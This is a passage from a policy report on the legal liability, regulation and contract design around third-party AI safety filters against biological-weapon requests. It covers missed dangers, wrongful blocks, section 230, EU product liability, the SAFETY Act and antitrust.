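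Trusted access works best for large institutions with a known address and a biosafety office. Students, independent researchers and new companies are harder to vet and will still be subject to the public filter. Applicants may also not know what they have to prove. In May 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers and government partners free access to GPT-Rosalind. According to the Miami Herald, the company had not published its vetting standards at launch. Carter and Butchello want vetting criteria to be transparent and consistent, so that responsible users in unusual circumstances can qualify.

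A vetted scientist can also turn out to be dangerous, or have their password stolen by someone dangerous. The developer therefore still needs a filter for trusted users, with a narrower definition of hazards than the public filter uses. Writing that definition takes more expertise, because it has to separate ordinary virology from the few steps that even a virologist should not get help with. A supplier could offer both definitions together and charge more for the narrower one, since it would affect the developer's most valuable scientific customers.

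## Who is liable when a filter fails

A filter can miss a dangerous request, and someone may use the model's answer to injure other people. It can also wrongly block a harmless request, which wastes a user's time or loses a business money. The victims of a miss usually have no contract with the developer or the supplier, whereas a blocked user has usually accepted the developer's terms, so different law applies to each failure. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of failure by a specialist filter. The nearest precedents come from security software.

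| Failure | Who might sue | Whom they might sue | Likely ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | Injured people | The developer | Negligence or product liability |
| Missed danger | Injured people | The supplier | Negligence, or in the EU a defective component |
| Missed danger | The developer | The supplier | Breach of contract |
| Wrongful block | A paying user | The developer | Breach of contract or misleading advertising |
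| Wrongful block | A business whose product the filter calls dangerous | The supplier | Interference with business or false advertising |

### Wrongful blocks and section 230

A blocked user has little chance of recovering much from the developer. Consumer terms of service generally let the developer refuse requests and limit its liability. A drug company with a negotiated contract has a better chance if the developer promised that the model would handle certain work.

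The supplier has no contract with that user, but a business could sue the supplier for driving customers away. This is most likely with filters that name someone, such as the wallet warnings that call a particular application malicious. In the US, the supplier's best defence may be section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section mainly protects websites from suits over what their users post, but section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects companies that give others the technical means to restrict access to material that is obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

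Antivirus companies have relied on that clause twice in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed software that showed advertisements. Kaspersky's antivirus program blocked the software as adware, and Zango sued for the lost business. The court ruled for Kaspersky, holding that the law covers suppliers of filtering software whose customers connect to a server, as Kaspersky's did to fetch updates. It did not decide whether Zango's software was objectionable, because Zango had not properly argued that it wasn't. One judge warned that a company could use such broad protection to block its competitors.

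Enigma and Malwarebytes sell competing security programs, and in 2016 Malwarebytes began labelling Enigma's as potentially unwanted. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the court held, by two votes to one, that the clause does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 it added that calling a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim, which the competitor can try to prove false, while "potentially unwanted" is an opinion. A filter supplier would therefore be safer reporting that a request falls under a restricted topic than calling anyone's work malicious.

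The clause would probably protect a specialist filter's honest mistakes, though several points are open. The law's definition of a covered supplier expressly includes providers of software that filters or screens content. A hosted service fits *Zango* better, because it clearly involves a server, than a supplier that hands over its weights and never connects again. Instructions for making a weapon are plausibly "otherwise objectionable", although some courts limit those words to material like the other items on the list. It shouldn't matter that the blocked material is the developer's own output, because the same court said in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) that this part of section 230 can protect even companies that helped create the content they restrict.

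A court could still hesitate because Kaspersky's customers chose their filter and could overrule it, while a chatbot's users can do neither. A supplier with a competing business faces more risk. If a drug company sold a filter that refused its competitors' chemistry, it would be in Malwarebytes' position.

Congress could also remove the defence. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would repeal section 230 two years after becoming law, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Even now, the clause is a doubtful defence against people harmed by something the filter missed, because they would be complaining that the filter failed to restrict it.

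### Missed dangers and negligence

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is less than *PL*, the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A developer deciding whether to buy a filter makes a similar calculation, but Hand's test counts the victims' losses as well as the developer's own.

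A court could apply the test to a filter's threshold. In the earlier example, a lower threshold caught three more harmful turns in every million but raised 9,000 more false alarms. Suppose each false alarm costs $1 in lost use, and each harmful turn that gets through has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The lower threshold would cost $9,000 and prevent $30,000 of damage on average, so keeping the higher one looks careless. If each false alarm costs $10, the lower threshold would cost $90,000, and rejecting it was reasonable. Nobody knows these numbers well. A developer that recorded its reasons when it chose the threshold would be much easier to defend than one that had to reconstruct them in court.

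Causation is harder for the victim to prove. The developer would argue that a criminal caused the harm, but a company that installed a filter against biological weapons would struggle to claim that it couldn't foresee someone trying to make one. The victim must also show that a better filter would probably have stopped this particular request. If a second filter catches 40% of the first one's misses, that average doesn't meet the "more likely than not" standard on its own. But if the developer kept the conversation, an expert can run the second filter on it to check whether it would have been blocked. The result could help either side, and a developer that failed to keep logs may have trouble justifying that.

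A supplier might argue that it owed no duty to third parties. But many American courts follow a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of case law. Under that rule, someone who agrees to provide a service that protects third parties can owe them reasonable care, for instance if the client relied on the service instead of taking its own precautions. A supplier would therefore be more exposed if the customer had switched off its own biology classifier and relied on the supplier's filter than if the customer had kept the classifier and added the filter to it.

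Victims might prefer product liability, which doesn't always require proof of carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot proceed only where they concerned the app's design.

Strict liability could go further by making developers pay when their models harm others, however careful they were. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that US courts already have a suitable rule, which they apply to ultrahazardous activities such as blasting with explosives. A developer couldn't defend itself under this rule by pointing to a good filter, but it would still want one, because every incident prevented would save it money. Courts usually reserve the rule for uncommon activities that stay dangerous even with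 reasonable care, so developers would object that millions of people use their models safely every day.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

When a supplier fails, the developer may find that it has signed away the right to recover most of its own losses. Delta Air Lines is in that position. It cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 and says it lost more than $500 million.

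In May 2025, Georgia state judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe cut back Delta's fraud claims against CrowdStrike but let the airline pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the ruling as a defeat for Delta, while Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says the airline can pursue much of its case. Reuters' description seems fairer because the surviving claims are serious, though the judge decided only that Delta could try to prove them. In its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence.

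Delta's contract with CrowdStrike may matter more than who was at fault. It caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to limit any award to single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta can't easily avoid the cap by suing for ordinary negligence, because the economic loss rule generally stops a customer from using negligence law to recover losses that its contract governs. Judge Ellerbe said that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to exclude the rule.

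Gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, matters because courts often refuse to let a contract limit liability for it. Delta bases its gross negligence claim on CrowdStrike's failure to test the update properly or release it in stages. A filter supplier that sent every customer an untested update would invite the same accusation. Delta's trespass claim rests on its assertion that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so a supplier also needs written permission for any change it makes on a developer's machines.

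Caps of this kind are normal. A commentator told Security Management, a trade magazine, that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, and that a plaintiff could win and still spend more on the case than it recovered. An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, may apply only to certain kinds of claims. According to its filing, CrowdStrike generally indemnifies customers against claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property. A developer that wants an indemnity against claims from people injured after a filter misses something would have to negotiate one.

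Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike for negligence. A federal court in Texas dismissed their case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on May 20, 2026. The trial judge relied on a federal law that bars many state claims about airline services, so the ruling gives filter suppliers little protection. Passengers have had more success suing the airline. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge let Delta's customers pursue some claims that the court had previously dismissed. An AI developer can likewise expect the public to sue it if its name is on the product.

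The expenses that follow a failure can ruin a supplier even if it never loses a case. Nearly two years after the outage, CrowdStrike recorded $18.1 million in expenses, net of insurance, from the outage and related matters in that one quarter. That is about six times what the specialist team in the earlier example costs in a year ($3 million).

### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it much easier to sue software makers. It treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took care, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

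The maker of a component is also liable if the developer built the component into its product and the component made that product defective. A component can be software or a connected digital service, so both a trained filter and a hosted one could count. A hazard definition alone probably wouldn't, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person.

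Several of the directive's details would affect a filter contract:

- The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the design of the developer's product or from the developer's instructions. If the developer chose a threshold against the supplier's advice, the supplier should keep a copy of that advice.
- A company remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, or from its failure to provide updates needed for safety.
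- A developer that has paid a victim can normally try to recover the money from the supplier. If the supplier is a small company, the developer can agree in the contract to give up that right. The $3 million team would probably be small enough, since the limit is 50 staff and about €10 million in turnover or assets.
- A criminal's part in the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Companies cannot use it to recover lost money, so it would not help a drug developer blocked by a filter or a bank robbed through a smart contract. People harmed because a filter missed a danger would also have to persuade a court that the model was defective and that they were suing over more than the information it gave. The directive makes this slightly easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in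 technically difficult cases, presume a defect that the victim has shown to be likely.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, a separate set of rules that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system, with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. National negligence law still governs most of those disputes.

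The EU AI Act places duties on the developer and has no mechanism for passing them to a filter supplier. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, including biological ones. They can follow a voluntary code of practice or show compliance in another way. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

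A developer that buys a filter to help it comply must still be able to show that the filter works. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the existing rules leave developers a lot of discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk. It recommends that developers report how well their safeguards perform and resist misuse, and assess trusted-access programmes separately. A developer that followed this advice would need the supplier's test results and the right to show them to regulators, so it should secure both in the contract.

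### The SAFETY Act as a shield

The US SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks because suppliers feared that one failure could bankrupt them. Specialist filter companies face the same risk.

A supplier applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which offers two main levels of protection. Under the lower level, designation, the supplier must carry as much insurance as the department requires, and its liability for an act of terrorism is capped at that amount. Victims can sue only in federal court and can't get punitive damages. The higher level, certification, also gives the supplier a presumed defence that victims can defeat only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the application.

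A filter against biological weapons has a reasonable case for designation. The Act covers software and services designed specifically to prevent or detect terrorism. The department considers whether a technology works, how large its maker's potential liability is, and whether the maker would sell it without protection. A filter with a narrow hazard definition fits these criteria better than a general guard model. No filter for AI conversations appears to have received the protection so far.

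The protection has large gaps. It applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an event was an act of terrorism. The act must be unlawful and use a weapon or method intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss, but it needs no political motive, so a poisoning by one person might qualify, while an accident would not. After a gunman attacked a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel owner MGM argued that its security contractor's certification protected it as well, then settled with the victims for $800 million before any court ruled on that argument.

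The Act also protects a supplier's customers, but only against claims about the protected technology. Victims could get around this protection by suing the developer over the model that produced the dangerous answer instead of the filter that let it through. The supplier also needs the department's approval for significant changes, which is difficult when a biology filter may change every few weeks. The supplier could ask the department to approve its method of updating and testing, so that routine changes would not need separate approval.

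A cap on liability also gives the supplier less reason to be careful. The department's review could make up for this if it included a hidden test that the supplier had to keep passing. A one-off review of documents would not help much.

### New bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Government evaluators would test models inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

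"Unintended actions" fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits a chatbot that answers a poisoner's question, because the chatbot only provides an answer and a person does the harm. The provision could therefore matter a good deal for filters that screen what agents do with wallets or industrial equipment, and much less for filters that screen conversations about biology. This depends largely on how the final text defines an action.

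The draft names developers, so it would affect a supplier mostly through its contract, where developers would try to pass on some of the new risk. Its civil penalties would go to the government, not to victims. States could add stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so a supplier might face different rules in each state.

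Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and, like the SAFE AI Act, focuses on harm that agents cause (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan group of senators has called for both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Liability for misuse would cover cases where a biology filter misses a request it was meant to catch. None of these proposals is law.

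### Antitrust risk when developers share a filter

Five competing developers that buy one filter together would split its cost, but section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A plaintiff who wins can recover three times its losses. Courts normally weigh the benefits of a joint safety standard against its harm to competition, and a filter against biological weapons has an obvious benefit.

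The antitrust risk comes from what else the developers agree on. If they all promised to use the same threshold, none could win customers by blocking fewer scientists. If they promised not to buy from anyone else, other suppliers could complain of a boycott. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code, and the Supreme Court let a plastics company's claim against one of them stand. Five developers bargaining together might also make up enough of the market to force the supplier's price below its costs.

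NSS Labs sued AMTSO and several antivirus vendors, accusing them of agreeing to boycott testers that did not follow AMTSO's standard. The Justice Department told the court that the law's gentler treatment of standards bodies depends on their being open and balanced. The suit ended without a ruling on the matter, but a board on which neither developers nor suppliers have a majority would help with antitrust as well as testing.

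A recent lawsuit gives developers reason to be nervous about sharing a filter. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that public statements add up to an agreement. Someone who challenged a shared filter would not have to, because the developers would have signed a contract. The dispute would then be about the contract's effects, and a narrow filter should be easier to defend on that point than a general slowdown.

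The antitrust protection in the 2015 information-sharing law covers exchanges of cyber-threat information but not joint purchases (Roll Call, 2026). Developers could instead notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of a joint research or standards project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages to actual losses. They could also ask the Justice Department for its view before they start. The safest arrangement would let each developer choose its own threshold, buy other filters and leave at any time. It would also admit any developer or supplier that met published conditions. Participants should not use it to discuss prices or release dates.

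### Dividing the duties

A contract can't stop an injured stranger from suing, but it can determine which company ultimately pays, which affects how careful each is. Suppose a serious incident would lead to $1 billion in damages. The supplier can spend $0.5 million a year finding gaps in its hazard definition, which lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 0.1 percentage points. The developer can spend $1 million a year checking that every route to the model passes through the filter, which lowers the chance by 0.3 points. The supplier's work prevents $1 million of expected damages a year and the developer's prevents $3 million, so both are worth doing.

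Each company will compare the cost of its own precaution with the damages that it would itself have to pay:

| Who pays after an incident | Supplier's yearly saving from its precaution | Does the supplier take it? | Developer's yearly saving from its precaution | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier up to its $3 million fee, developer the rest | $3,000 | No | $2.99 million | Yes |
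| Supplier everything, but it has only $10 million | $10,000 | No | $2.97 million | Yes |
| Supplier everything, and it can pay | $1 million | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Supplier 60%, developer 40%, and both can pay | $0.6 million | Yes | $1.2 million | Yes |

Only the last arrangement makes both companies careful, but it requires a supplier that can pay $600 million, or 200 times its yearly fee, and few specialists could. A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A full indemnity from a small supplier therefore gives the developer little protection. If the supplier is large, the indemnity could make the developer careless about coverage, which only the developer can check.

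The developer would do better to pay for the precaution directly. It could cap the supplier's liability at the fee and add $0.6 million a year, payable only if the supplier does the agreed work and passes the hidden tests. Each side could then find out whether the other had done its job without waiting for a disaster. The supplier would earn $0.1 million more than the work costs, and the developer would pay $0.6 million to avoid about $1 million of expected damages.

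A workable contract might divide the duties like this:

| Duty | Who has it | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the hazard definition up to date | Supplier | It loses the extra payment |
| Meet the minimum detection rate for each theme | Supplier | It repairs the filter at its own expense, and the developer may leave |
| Cover every route and keep logs | Developer | It bears all losses from unscreened traffic |
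| Choose the threshold within the agreed limits | Developer | It bears losses from any choice outside them |
| Test an update, then install it in stages | Supplier tests, developer installs | Each bears the losses from its own step |
| Report a known miss within a day | Both | The one that stayed silent loses the benefit of any cap |
| Answer users' appeals against blocks | Developer, with the supplier correcting wrong labels | The developer compensates users under its own terms |

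If a contractor got a dangerous answer through a platform the filter didn't screen, the developer would pay, however good the filter was. If the filter missed a request because the supplier had ignored an expert's warning about a missing topic, the supplier would pay up to its cap, or more if it had been grossly negligent. If a new kind of request got past a filter that had passed every test, the developer would bear most of the loss, because it has more money than the supplier, earns far more from the model, and decided to release it.

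The last two rows of the table need careful drafting. A duty to report misses works only if reporting is safe, so an honest report should not count as an admission of fault. Making the supplier compensate every wrongly blocked user would push it to flag too little, so a bonus based on the measured rates of both misses and wrongful blocks would be a better incentive.
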